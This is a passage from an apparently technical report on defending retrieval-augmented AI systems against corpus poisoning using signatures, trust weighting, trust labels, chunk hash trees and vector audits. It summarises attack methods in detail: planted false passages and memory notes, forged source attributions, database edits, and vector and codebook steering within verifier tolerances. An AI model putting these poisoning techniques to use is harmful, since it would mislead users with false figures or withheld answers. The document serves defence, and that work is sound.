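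Measurements of C2PA's official library are in the same range as Patil's estimate. CodSpeed reports that reading a signed 100-kilobyte file takes from 2.7 milliseconds of simulated processor time for a TIFF image to 12.1 milliseconds for a PNG. The published tests don't include a plain text file. The closest is SVG, an image format written as text, at 8.5 milliseconds.

| Operation | Time per document | 100,000 documents, one at a time |
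|---|---|---|
| Reading a signed TIFF (CodSpeed) | 2.7 ms | 4.5 minutes |
| *RAGShield* estimate (Patil) | 6 ms | 10 minutes |
| Reading a signed SVG (CodSpeed) | 8.5 ms | 14 minutes |
| Reading a signed PNG (CodSpeed) | 12.1 ms | 20 minutes |
| One network request, assuming 100 ms | 100 ms | 2.8 hours |

A document with a long history takes more work to verify. If it contains ingredients with their own manifests, the verifier has to check all of them, including the ingredients of ingredients. But if the verifier trusts the tool that added an ingredient, C2PA allows it to compare one hash and rely on the result that the tool recorded.

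Attackers can also make verification slow by submitting a manifest with an enormous number of assertions, each of which the verifier must hash. CodSpeed lists a proposed change to the official library that would cap this number. Operators should also limit the manifest's size and the verification time per file. A document that exceeds a limit should stay out of the index until a person has looked at it, because otherwise attackers could get around the check by exceeding the limit.

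### Network requests and live web pages

These processing times exclude waiting for other servers, which can take far longer than the cryptography. The 100 milliseconds in the table is an illustrative assumption, and a slow server could take several seconds.

Revocation queries add less than the table implies because the verifier makes them per certificate, not per document. If 100,000 documents come from 300 signers and each chain has two certificates to check, the verifier needs at most 600 queries. At 100 milliseconds each, 600 queries take a minute. A response usually includes an expiry time, and the verifier can reuse it until then. The saving disappears if every document has a different certificate, as might happen when the signers are individual devices.

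Requests for external manifests are harder to reduce, because each document has its own manifest. Fetching 100,000 of them one after another would take 2.8 hours, although making 20 requests at a time would cut this to just over 8 minutes. Publishers may not welcome that many simultaneous requests. Some requests will also fail, and if 1% do, the operator will have 1,000 documents in the "could not check" group and need a way to retry them.

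Following an address in a stranger's document is also a security risk, since the address might point to a server inside the operator's own network. The verifier should connect only to public addresses and stop when it reaches a set time or download limit. C2PA sensibly requires a verifier to validate a claim before fetching any of its assertions stored elsewhere, and to fetch nothing if it rejects the claim.

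For a stored corpus, all this happens before anyone asks a question. Patil estimates that *RAGShield* adds about 10 milliseconds to the roughly 500 that a question typically takes. Most of the added time is for reranking, further content checks and logging. It does not verify signatures again, because it has already stored the results.

A system that searches the live web cannot prepare this way. Suppose it retrieves five pages, and each needs one request to fetch an external manifest and another to look up the certificate's status. At 100 milliseconds per request and 10 for the calculations, one page takes 210 milliseconds. Checking all five at once would lengthen a 500-millisecond answer by about 40%. Checking them in turn would add just over a second and triple the wait. Either way, one slow server can delay the whole answer, so the operator has to decide how long to wait and what to do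 with a page whose result comes too late.

The system can reuse a verdict if the page's hash has not changed, but this does not help with pages that change on every visit. Some search services return extracted text instead of the original page, which the system cannot verify. An operator who wants verified answers from a few important publishers would do better to copy those publishers' pages into the corpus every night.

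Staff time may cost more than any of this. In the invented audit of 10,000 tax documents, 150 had signatures that failed. A computer taking 6 milliseconds per document could check the whole corpus in a minute, but a person spending five minutes on each failure would need more than twelve hours. Sorting the failures by publisher and failure code first would shorten the work, because a single misconfigured server can break the signature on every leaflet it delivers.

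## Choosing between excluding unsigned documents and ranking them lower

Once the software has stored a verdict for each document, the operator has to decide how to treat unsigned documents. An admission rule excludes them, and trust weighting ranks them lower. With a third option, a trust label, the software adds a note to the prompt telling the model which passages come from an accepted signer, leaving the index and ranking unchanged.

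Few researchers have tested any of these rules. Xu and colleagues found four papers on defences that begin with the corpus, but two of those trace a bad answer to its source after the system has given it. RAGShield, which Patil published in April 2026 and later rewrote, is a useful worked example because its first version combines all three rules. A separate white paper with nearly the same name, *RAG Shield* (2026), had proposed signature checks and authority-weighted retrieval two months earlier.

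### RAGShield's formula

RAGShield sorts documents into trust tiers, with values from 1.0 at the top to 0.1 at the bottom. It ranks them by

score = similarity × trust^α

The exponent α sets how much trust counts. At α = 0, every trust value becomes 1 and the system ranks by similarity alone.

Suppose a user asks about the filing threshold. The tax agency's signed leaflet has a similarity of 0.72 and a trust value of 1.0. A forged, unsigned page has a similarity of 0.90, because its writer copied the wording of the question, and a trust value of 0.1. The leaflet scores 0.72 whatever α is, since 1.0 to any power is 1. The forgery ranks higher only if

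0.90 × 0.1^α > 0.72

Dividing by 0.90 gives 0.1^α > 0.8, which is true when α is below about 0.097.

| α | Forged page | Signed leaflet | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Forged page |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Forged page |
| 0.097 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Level |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.72 | Signed leaflet |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.72 | Signed leaflet |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.72 | Signed leaflet |

Even a small α puts the leaflet first. But the formula does not account for a page's accuracy. If the tax charity's unsigned explainer also has a similarity of 0.90, it gets the same score as the forgery at every α.

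At α = 1, the weighting is close to exclusion. An unsigned chunk with a perfect similarity of 1 would score only 0.1, so any signed chunk with a similarity above 0.1 would outrank it. In a corpus about tax, most signed chunks would probably exceed that similarity for most tax questions, including questions they do not answer, and five of them would fill the prompt.

### Five places to fill

Ranking the leaflet first is not enough, because the model reads all five retrieved chunks. Suppose the leaflet is the only signed document that gives the filing threshold, and the next-best signed chunks, which cover other tax matters, have a similarity of 0.40. At α = 0.2, the forgery scores 0.57 and ranks second, so the model reads two thresholds, $15,000 and $25,000. If the attacker planted five such pages, four of them would take the remaining places in the prompt.

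To keep the forgery out of the prompt, the operator has to set α above 0.352, which brings the forgery's score below 0.40. Only the charity's explainer covers a second question, about a tax relief. The explainer has a similarity of 0.90 and the best signed chunks again have 0.40, so it also drops out of the prompt when α passes 0.352. No setting of α removes the forgery from the first prompt and keeps the explainer in the second.

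Trust weighting works better when several signed documents answer the same question. If five signed chunks about the threshold had a similarity of at least 0.70, the forgery would drop out of the results once α passed 0.109. The operator could then choose an α of 0.2 and still keep the explainer for the question about tax relief. But a forgery that matched the tax relief question as closely as the explainer does would also be retrieved. Weighting therefore leaves questions without several signed answers roughly as exposed as before.

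### Trust weighting in an agent's memory

The best test of trust weighting comes from a related kind of system. An AI agent with a persistent memory stores notes from past sessions and retrieves them much as a RAG system retrieves documents. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis gives each note a trust value according to the channel it arrived through, without using signatures. It adds trust to similarity instead of multiplying them:

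score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms

Notes from untrusted channels have a trust value of 0, and ordinary internal notes have 0.7. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted note outranks an internal one when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the default weights of 0.15 for trust (w_t) and 0.60 for similarity (w_s), that margin is 0.175.

Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a public test of long-term memory, and had a model write three short false notes for each. The false notes reused the question's wording, contained no instructions, and made up about 1.2% of the stored notes. A four-stage content filter, which had caught 83% of the indirect prompt injections in a separate test, blocked none of the 360 false notes, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

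The default trust weight made almost no difference. The false notes had gained 0.32 in similarity by echoing the questions, well over the margin of 0.175. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544.

| Contents of the memory | Trust weighting | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| False notes, all marked untrusted | Off | 30.0% |
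| | Default | 31.7% |
| | Raised | 47.5% |
| False notes plus many harmless untrusted notes | Off | 31.7% |
| | Raised | 70.0% |
| No false notes, but the needed evidence marked untrusted | Off | 85.8% |
| | Raised | 4.2% |

The 70% comes from a favorable test, as Karunanidhi acknowledges. None of the harmless untrusted notes in that test contained an answer, so removing them only removed distractions. In the last test, the answers were in untrusted notes and there was no attack. The raised weight kept all of those notes from the model for all 120 questions. The model mostly declined to answer instead of inventing something, so users would have gone without answers but seldom received false ones.

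Raising the weight also did not remove all the false notes. In the first set of tests, they still filled 8.8% of the retrieved places, down from 20%. In the second set, harmless untrusted notes, which nobody had written to match the questions, fell to zero. The two sets used different collections, but the results fit the arithmetic, since the penalty for being untrusted is easiest to overcome when the writer knows the question.

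Karunanidhi concludes that, for this kind of score, any weight strong enough to stop such an attacker also excludes honest untrusted text. RAGShield's multiplication changes the size of the penalty but has the same weakness, because it also gives equally similar unsigned texts the same score. The measurements come from one memory system and one embedding model. A system with more widely spread similarity scores would have a wider range of weights between too weak and too strong.

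Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how many of the retrieved places untrusted text can fill, but did not build or test such a cap. With a cap of one place in five, an attacker who planted five pages would get only one of them to the model. That would help, but the *DenialRAG* experiments showed that a single planted text can be enough for an attack to succeed.

A cap on unsigned passages could work well with defences that compare the retrieved passages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a three-stage defence that also weights text by its provenance, recovers the right answer only while planted text is a minority of what the system retrieves. A cap of two in five would keep outsiders' planted text in the minority, as long as there is enough signed text to fill the other three places. But when only an unsigned page has the answer, it has to compete for those two places with planted pages written to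 match the question.

### The claim that partial signing gives proportional protection

Operators will seldom have a fully signed corpus, so it matters how much protection they get from a partly signed one. The first version of RAGShield includes a theorem on this. If a share p of the documents is signed, Patil claims,

attack success ≤ (1 − p) × attack success without the defence

With 95% of documents signed and an attack that normally works 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.05 × 90% = 4.5%.

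The formula is right only when every genuine document is signed and the system excludes unsigned text. In that case, p is 1 and an outsider's success is zero. Otherwise, the result depends on whether the system admits unsigned text, not on p.

Suppose 95,000 of a corpus's 100,000 documents are signed, and the system still admits unsigned ones. An attacker adds five unsigned passages about the filing threshold. Unless the system also ranks unsigned text lower, the attack should still work about 90% of the time, because the five passages compete only with the few documents close to the question and the other signed documents make no difference. The formula still gives a success rate of about 4.5% because it uses the signed share of the whole corpus, which falls only from 95% to 94.995%.

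If the system excludes unsigned text, the outsider's five passages never enter the index, and the attack fails whether publishers signed 95% of the genuine documents or 30%. At 30%, however, users lose many more answers. The signed share therefore helps to predict how many answers users lose through exclusion, but is little help in predicting how often an attack succeeds.

The formula would make more sense if p were the chance that a filter catches any given planted passage. Even then, it would be too optimistic for an attacker who plants several. If a filter catches each passage independently with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

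1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

For trust weighting, a more useful number is q, the share of questions for which signed chunks fill all five places ahead of any planted text. In the hypothetical audit of the tax corpus, one possibility was that 600 of 2,000 questions got five chunks from accepted signers and the other 1,400 got none. If the weighting kept planted text out of those 600, q would be 30%. An attack that works 90% of the time on the remaining questions would then succeed on 0.7 × 90% = 63% of all questions.

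Even that average overstates how well the defence works, because attackers choose their questions. Someone who wants to mislead users about a particular tax relief can see whether the agency has published any documents on it. If it hasn't, the attack works 90% of the time, however well signed documents cover other subjects.

### RAGShield's results by attacker

Patil tested the first version against several kinds of attacker, including outsiders with no signature, forgers with a false one, and insiders with a valid one. Signature checks alone stopped the outsiders and forgers, but insider attacks still succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, the same as with no defence.

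This limits the (1 − p) formula further, because signing every document doesn't stop someone who can sign.

Patil also ran the system's content checks without the signature checks, and the attack success rate was 0% for every kind of attacker. Adding signatures could not lower that rate, so it is impossible to tell what they contributed to the combined system.

The test doesn't support trust weighting either. The results did not change when Patil varied α from 0, which switches the weighting off, to 3. One likely reason is that the other layers had already removed the planted text, so there was none left for the weighting to rank lower.

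Attacks succeeded more often, 17.5% of the time, when an insider edited a document already in the corpus instead of adding a new one. A check that runs only when a document arrives cannot catch later edits.

RAGShield's 0% attack success rates are less impressive given how it was tested. The corpus had only 500 passages, and Patil simulated the signatures, the trust-labelled prompts and the rival defences. The attacks were also weak. With no defence, the insiders' attacks failed about nine times in ten, whereas Zou and colleagues misled an undefended system on more than nine questions in ten. Xu and colleagues caution against ranking success rates from papers with different attackers, budgets and targets, so RAGShield's 0% does not show that it is better than a defence that let 10% of attacks succeed in another paper.

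The case for an admission rule therefore rests mainly on its logic, which assumes that the software works correctly and that no accepted signer signs the attacker's text. An experiment could usefully measure how often those assumptions fail and how many answers the system loses because of the rule, but Patil's test measured neither.

### Comparing the numbers themselves

Patil's later version reverses the first one's main finding about content checks. The first version relied on embedding vectors to spot suspicious text, but the later one shows that these vectors barely change when somebody alters a number.

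In one example, changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the old and new passages with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A change of $50,000 moved the vector no more than a change of $1. Patil tried 174 such changes with two embedding models. A detector that flags any change larger than 0.05 caught none of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 caught one change with one model and three with the other.

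Patil offers a proof as well. Many embedding models compute a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and average them. If a number takes up t of a passage's n tokens, and changing a token moves its vector by at most B, the average moves by at most

(t / n) × B

For a number that takes up two tokens in a passage of 100, that is 2% of B. The formula doesn't include the size of the change in dollars. The proof has a gap, because in modern models changing a token also changes the vectors of the tokens around it, so more than t vectors change. But the measurements are clear and don't depend on the proof.

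The new version extracts the numbers and compares them directly. It turns a sentence into a record such as "standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, dollars" and looks for the same item in a registry of figures from other documents. If three other sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, the system blocks the passage.

Patil built a corpus of 2,742 passages from five publications of the US Internal Revenue Service and generated 430 attacks by changing figures in them. The new version caught all 430, while a detector based on embedding vectors missed 82%. In a smaller test with 100 attacks, the vector check, which Patil labels the first version's method, missed 79%. The zeros reported for the first version evidently depended on attacks that were easy to spot.

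The perfect score covers only figures that appeared in at least two passages. Patil attacked no others, because the system needs a second source for comparison. Of the registry's 199 different items, only 86 met that condition. The test did not cover the other 113, which have only one source, like the filing threshold that appears only in the leaflet. When Patil simulated attackers who knew how the system worked, 43 of 139 changed figures got past it, in each case because the software did not recognise the number as written.

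The test also does not show how often the system blocks genuine text. Patil measured false alarms on 100 general encyclopedia passages that contained no government figures, so the system had nothing to flag. A real update is harder to handle because the new leaflet contradicts every older document, as when the agency raises the threshold from $15,000 to $16,000. The system has a calendar of the months in which agencies normally announce new figures, but an attacker can read it too.

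A signature would help here because the operator could let the agency's signed leaflet update the registry and treat the same new figure in an unsigned page as suspicious. The later version of RAGShield uses real signatures, but Patil reports no run with signatures alone, so neither version shows how much signature checks add to good content checks.

### Telling the model what to trust

A trust label keeps the most text available because it neither excludes documents nor ranks them lower. But it relies on the model to act on the label, and experiments have had mixed results.

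*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), which studies systems that build a graph of facts from their documents, reports the most encouraging test. The researchers added a sentence to each passage rating its trustworthiness out of 5, giving questionable sources a 3 and clean ones a 5. The attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, a large improvement for one sentence per passage, although nearly half the attacks still worked.

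The labels in that test were unrealistically accurate, because the questionable sources got the lower score and the clean ones got the higher score. If the scores were based on signatures, the tax charity's unsigned explainer would score as low as a forgery, and the study did not measure how such labels would affect correct answers. The researchers also added the labels before the system built its graph, so part of the benefit may have come from that stage rather than from the prompt.

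Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a warning more directly in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, multiple-choice questions and a mock web excerpt in which a professor or the user's dog favoured one option, which was nearly always wrong. In some runs, they added a sentence that called the excerpt untrusted and told the model not to rely on it.

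They measured the excerpt's influence in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model picks the suggested option. For Qwen, the professor's suggestion raised the log-odds by 3.67 on average without the warning and by 1.71 with it. If the model would otherwise pick an option 20% of the time, an increase of 3.67 would raise this to about 91%, and an increase of 1.71 to about 58%. The warning removed much of the excerpt's influence, but the model would still pick the suggested option far more often than without the excerpt. The results for Gemma and for the dog followed the same pattern.

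Numerical ratings did worse. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues told the models how often a predictor was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its suggestion should have no effect. By Bayes' rule, a predictor with accuracy r should change the log-odds by

log(3r / (1 − r))

The log-odds should not change when a predictor's stated accuracy is 25%, and should fall when it is lower. But a predictor with a stated accuracy of 25% raised the log-odds by 2.70 in Qwen and 1.59 in Gemma, and even one with a stated accuracy of 0% raised them. Going from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. If an operator writes "trust: 0.1" beside a passage, a small model probably won't discount the passage nearly as much as the label implies.

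Larger models have also done poorly when they had to judge sources by name. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a particular news site had given a different figure. The 132 sites varied in reliability and popularity. A sensible reader would shift their answer further towards a reliable site's figure than an unreliable one's, but the models did so at a rate near chance. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small.

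The newer and larger models were no better at this, although they were better at recognising when a claim brought them closer to the truth. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may do better. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that simple instructions helped, such as asking the model to rate the source's reliability before answering. A much smaller trial in *ConflictScore* (2026) found almost no benefit from a similar step. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b assessed how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers, and its score on a test of truthfulness rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

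*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that all the models it tested preferred information with a stated source over information without one. An attacker can exploit this by writing "according to the tax agency" in a forged page. The operator's software should therefore put labels in a fixed place outside the passage and remove any imitation labels from the passage. Even then, the model receives the label and the forged text in the same prompt, and nothing forces it to give the label priority.

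None of these experiments used labels from a signature check. Their results may be mixed partly because the system in *GraphRAG under Fire* had trusted text on the same subject to use instead, while Guo and colleagues gave the model a single suggestion and nothing to compare it with. A label is probably most useful when signed and unsigned passages disagree, because the model then has an alternative. When only unsigned text covers a question, the label mainly gives the model a reason to express doubt.

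Wording the label as an instruction seems better than giving a score. For example, the prompt could tell the model to take figures only from passages marked as signed, and to name the source if it must use an unsigned one. The software can also show users the label beside the citation, which works even if the label doesn't affect the model's answer.

### Matching the rule to the corpus

Whether to exclude unsigned documents or rank them lower depends mostly on whether signed documents contain the answers users need. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested a filter that used a hash list rather than signature checks. The filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean documents because the list covered the official regulations the questions were about.

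*CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG, a defence that removes retrieved passages when their vectors cluster suspiciously. On questions about invented events, which a model cannot answer from memory, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79% with no attack under way. A model also can't have learned in training about a filing threshold that changed last month.

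| Corpus | Rule for unsigned text | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's own approved documents, or a knowledge pack | Exclude it | Accepted signers who sign bad text |
| Official publications with good but incomplete signed coverage | Exclude it for high-stakes questions; cap it and label it for the rest | Planted text on questions that signed documents do not cover |
| Many independent publishers, few of whom sign | Admit it with a cap or a mild weight, and label it | Most attacks by outsiders |

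An organisation that controls its own documents should exclude unsigned ones from retrieval. It can sign each document when someone approves it, so the rule loses few answers. A missing signature usually means that somebody skipped a step, which staff can correct in minutes. The same applies to knowledge packs.

The tax agency's public service belongs in the second group. For sensitive questions, the first version of RAGShield ignores documents below a minimum level of trust, which would suit this service. The service would then use only signed text to answer a question about the filing threshold, but could also use the charity's page to answer one about finding a local adviser. If the signed documents contained no threshold, the service would decline to answer and refer the user to the agency, because a wrong figure could lead someone to miss a legal deadline.

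That arrangement depends on the software correctly identifying sensitive questions. A user who asks "do I need to do anything this year?" may be asking about the threshold without using the word. The operator should therefore apply the strict rule whenever the classification is uncertain, and check a sample of the questions that the software classified as harmless.

Few websites sign their documents today, so excluding unsigned documents from a corpus that copies thousands of websites would remove nearly everything. Ranking signed documents slightly higher can still help them on the questions they cover, and labels can show users where an answer came from. But most of the protection has to come from other measures, such as comparing several independent sources. An operator who describes this system as secured by signatures would give users false assurance.

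Before choosing, the operator can run the same 200 logged questions under each rule, once on the clean corpus and once on a test copy with planted passages. For each run, staff should count the correct answers, the attacker's answers and the refusals. The attack success rate alone can be misleading, because a system that refuses every question has a rate of zero.

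## Keeping the protection after documents are split and indexed

The agency signs its leaflet as one file, but the RAG system searches unsigned vectors and gives the model unsigned chunks of text instead of that file. If someone with database access changes $15,000 to $25,000 in one chunk, the archived leaflet still passes every check, and the model receives the wrong figure under the agency's name.

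The database software probably won't detect a change to the stored vectors. *VectorSmuggle* surveyed seven popular tools for storing vectors in May 2026, including Qdrant, Pinecone and pgvector. Most control who can log in, but none has a built-in check for altered vectors. Operators have to add their own checks on both the text and the vectors.

### A hash for every chunk

Suppose the leaflet splits into eight chunks. Chunk 3 gives the filing threshold, and chunk 4 explains that self-employed people must file however much they earn.

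The simplest protection is to store a hash of each chunk. Right after splitting the leaflet, the software hashes each chunk and signs the list of eight hashes. When a search returns chunk 3, the software hashes it again and compares the result with the third entry. The eight 32-byte hashes take up 256 bytes. The list needs a signature because anyone who can edit a chunk in the database can probably edit an unsigned hash stored beside it. As with intake records, the signing key should not be accessible from the database.

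The list should also contain the hash of the original leaflet and the version of the splitting software. An auditor can then check the agency's signature on the original, split it again and confirm that they get the same eight chunks. Without these two entries, the list shows only that the chunks have not changed since the operator made them.

A hash tree does the same job with a single signed hash for the whole set. The software combines the chunk hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains:

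- h1 to h8 are the hashes of the eight chunks
- h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78
- h1234 = H(h12, h34), and likewise h5678
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

The operator signs only the root. To prove that chunk 3 belongs to the set, it sends the chunk with the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The recipient computes h3 from the chunk, h34 from h3 and h4, h1234 from h12 and h34, and the root from h1234 and h5678. If the figure in chunk 3 has changed, h3 and every hash computed from it, including the root, are different.

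This proof takes 96 bytes, compared with 256 for the list. The difference is much larger in a big corpus, because doubling the number of chunks adds only one hash to the proof. With 100,000 chunks, the list takes 3.2 MB and a proof takes 544 bytes.

An operator that only checks its own database can use the list without a tree. The tree is useful when chunks go to somebody who doesn't have the list, such as an auditor or another agency. Signing every chunk separately would also work, but old chunks would keep their valid signatures after the agency issues a new edition. If the new edition raises the threshold from $15,000 to $16,000, somebody with database access could put the old chunk back. With a tree, a recipient who knows the new edition's root would reject the old chunk because it doesn't match that root.

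The agency could split the leaflet itself and sign the root, so that its signature would cover the chunks. Operators would then have to use the agency's chunks, even if longer or shorter ones suited their systems better. Most operators will probably build their own lists or trees and link them to the signed original.

### A genuine chunk out of context

Chunk 3 can pass all these checks and still mislead a self-employed user, because the exception is in chunk 4. The proof for chunk 3 includes the hash of chunk 4, but nobody can read the exception from a hash. A chunk can also lose the heading that limits a figure to one tax year, or the sentence that introduces the figure as a common mistake.

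*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis from November 2026, found this kind of error without any attacker. When asked two questions about which official document a value came from, its LightRAG system named the wrong document or none with all three test corpora. With each of the two corpora that contained recent amendments, the system also presented a rule that was not yet in force as current in one of five answers. The thesis links these errors to missing information about editions in the chunks. A dozen questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the cause would affect any system that splits dated documents.

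Operators can reduce the problem by including the document's title, edition, effective date, section heading and chunk position in the data they hash. The software can then put these details in the prompt beside the text and use the position to fetch neighbouring chunks. For a question about the threshold, the model would receive chunks 2 to 4 instead of chunk 3 alone. The extra chunks take up more of the prompt, and an exception several pages away would still be missing.

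An attacker can also influence the answer without changing any text, by controlling which genuine chunks the search returns. The search depends entirely on the vectors.

### Harmless text with a chosen vector

Knowledge packs often contain vectors as well as text, because computing vectors on a small device is slow. The publisher's signature covers both, but it does not show that each vector represents its text. In November 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, who had earlier tested signed packs on a Raspberry Pi, published *Signed but Steerable*, a study of this gap.

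The assumed attacker is a dishonest insider at the publisher, or an intruder in its production system. Every passage in the pack is harmless enough to pass human review. The attacker replaces some of the vectors with others that bring the wrong passages to the top of the search results, then has the pack signed as usual. Reviewers cannot tell whether a vector matches its passage by looking at the several hundred numbers that make up the vector.

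The obvious check is for the device to recompute each vector from the text and compare the two. They will rarely be identical, even when the original was computed correctly, because computers round decimal arithmetic and different machines add numbers in different orders, so the last digits vary. The verifier therefore accepts a vector if its cosine similarity to the recomputed one is above some threshold, such as 0.99.

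That tolerance sounds strict, but it allows an angle of 8.1° between the two vectors. Whether 8.1° matters depends on how far ahead the right passage is. Suppose the vector for a user's question is 40° from the right passage and 45° from its nearest rival. The right passage leads by 5°, which the researchers call the margin:

margin = angle to the nearest rival − angle to the right passage

The attacker's best move is to turn the rival's vector directly towards the question as far as the verifier allows. With a tolerance of 0.99, the rival moves from 45° to 36.9° and overtakes the right passage at 40°. With a tolerance of 0.999, it can move only 2.6°, to 42.4°, and stays behind. An attacker can therefore take first place, or hijack the question, whenever

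margin < arccos(tolerance)

where arccos converts the cosine into an angle. This is the margin law. Across many questions, the share that an attacker can hijack is simply the share with margins below that angle. If five questions have margins of 1°, 2°, 4°, 6° and 12°, a tolerance of 0.999 exposes two of them and a tolerance of 0.99 exposes four.

The law assumes that the attacker changes only the rival's vector. An attacker who can also turn the right passage's vector away from the question gets twice the angle. At 0.999 that is 5.1°, just enough to overcome the 5° lead in the example, so the study's figures are somewhat low for an attacker who controls the whole pack.

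### How many questions have small margins

The researchers used two embedding models to measure margins for thousands of questions from SQuAD 2.0, the reading-comprehension set from their earlier study. The median margin was 5.2° with the larger model, BGE-M3, and 7.4° with the smaller one, MiniLM. The table gives the share of questions that an attacker could hijack. In the "unknown wording" rows, the attacker knows other questions about the same passage but not the user's exact question.

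| Embedding model | Tolerance 0.99999976 (0.04°) | Tolerance 0.999 (2.6°) | Tolerance 0.99 (8.1°) | Tolerance 0.904 (25.3°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 0.49% | 24.6% | 74.9% | 100% |
| BGE-M3, unknown wording | 0.05% | 4.5% | 21.7% | 81.2% |
| MiniLM | 0.24% | 16.8% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| MiniLM, unknown wording | 0.03% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 44.0% |

The strictest tolerance allows only for the rounding difference between two types of processor. The loosest is what a verifier would need if it computed MiniLM's vectors with 8-bit integers, a common way to save time on small devices. The researchers compared such vectors with full-precision ones and set the threshold so that about 99.9% of honest vectors passed. This tolerance, chosen to avoid false alarms, left almost every question open to an attack.

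These percentages cover only questions for which the right passage ranked first before the attack (78% of questions with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM). At 0.999, about 19% of all questions were exposed with BGE-M3 and about 12% with MiniLM. Each question was counted separately, so one altered pack would not necessarily hijack all the exposed questions at once.

Some of the exposure is harmless. In four other test corpora, a few correct passages had exact copies, and it doesn't matter which copy ranks first. At the tolerance for rounding differences, 5.5% of questions were exposed in the worst corpus, but only 1.2% after the researchers excluded the copies. Two editions of a tax leaflet are more worrying because their vectors can be almost identical even though they give different tax thresholds.

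Operators can measure their own exposure without running an attack, using honest vectors, a log of questions and the passage that should come first for each question. The margin law then gives the exposed share at any tolerance. The result applies only to that corpus and embedding model, so operators should not copy a tolerance from another system.

### An attack on a compressed index

Many databases compress vectors instead of storing them in full. A common method, product quantisation, cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with a code, which is the number of the most similar entry in a shared codebook. This reduces each MiniLM vector from 1,536 bytes to 48.

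Compression makes the vectors less accurate. In an index of 57,638 documents from a financial question set, a vector rebuilt from its codes could differ from the original by up to 38°. An audit that compares rebuilt vectors with recomputed ones has to accept differences that large, or it will reject legitimate documents. By the margin law, a tolerance of 38° exposes every question. Lighter compression, which uses one byte for each number in the vector, exposed 8.3% of questions.

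The researchers then attacked the product-quantised index. They drew 60 questions at random from those with the right document in first place. For each question, they chose an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its codes to raise its score, staying within the audit's tolerance. All 60 altered documents passed the audit, and 15 of them (25%) rose to first place.

That is well below 100% because this attack was harder. The margin law assumes that the attacker promotes the nearest rival, but here the attacker had to promote a document ranked much lower, using only codebook entries. The method of choosing codes was also simple, so a better one might succeed more often. With 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval is 16% to 37%.

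### What happened to the answers

To test whether steered retrieval changes answers, the researchers again used a Raspberry Pi 5 and Qwen2.5-3B, with 100 questions that the corpus could answer. They added one passage to the corpus, an editorial note stating that the requested information was not available in the collection. The text stayed the same throughout, but for each question they gave the note a vector as close to the question as the verifier would allow. The model read the top three passages.

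| Condition | Note reached the model | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Tolerance of 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Tolerance of 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

At the looser tolerance, the attack reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%. Nearly all the lost answers became refusals, while wrong answers barely changed, from 12% to 11%. For example, a user of the tax service would be told that the filing threshold was unavailable, although the correct chunk was in the corpus.

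At a tolerance of 0.999 the attack had almost no effect, even though a quarter of questions are at risk with BGE-M3 under the margin law. The note was about a different subject from the questions, so its honest vector was too far from theirs for a 2.6° turn to get it retrieved. An attacker needs a loose tolerance to deliver one particular passage, but can manage with a much stricter one if the aim is only to swap the right passage for a close neighbour, such as last year's edition.

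The experiment assumes reviewers would approve the note. Some probably would, since a sentence about missing information contains no false figure and no obvious command. But a reviewer who knew the text was going to a language model might ask why the note was there.

### Storing the verifier's own codes

The most direct remedy is for the device to discard the publisher's vectors and search with vectors it computes from the text, so that the publisher's vectors can't influence the results. With MiniLM, the Raspberry Pi computed vectors for its whole corpus in 73 seconds at full precision and 42 seconds with 8-bit integers. With BGE-M3, this took almost 29 minutes in the earlier study, so the remedy is quick only with a small embedding model.

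For a compressed index, the researchers propose comparing codes instead of measuring angles. The verifier computes the vector from the text, converts it to codes with a trusted codebook, and compares them with the stored codes. If the stored codes really came from that text, the two sets usually match exactly, because small rounding differences seldom change a code.

Rounding differences occasionally lead two honest machines to store different codes for the same input. Suppose code 1 stands for values from 0.10 to 0.20 and code 2 for values from 0.20 to 0.30. If the verifier computes 0.14, rounding cannot explain a stored code of 2, so the verifier rejects the vector. If it computes 0.1999999, another honest machine might have got 0.2000001 and stored code 2, so the verifier accepts either code but writes its own into the index. This last step, which the researchers call canonicalisation,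 removes the publisher's remaining influence.

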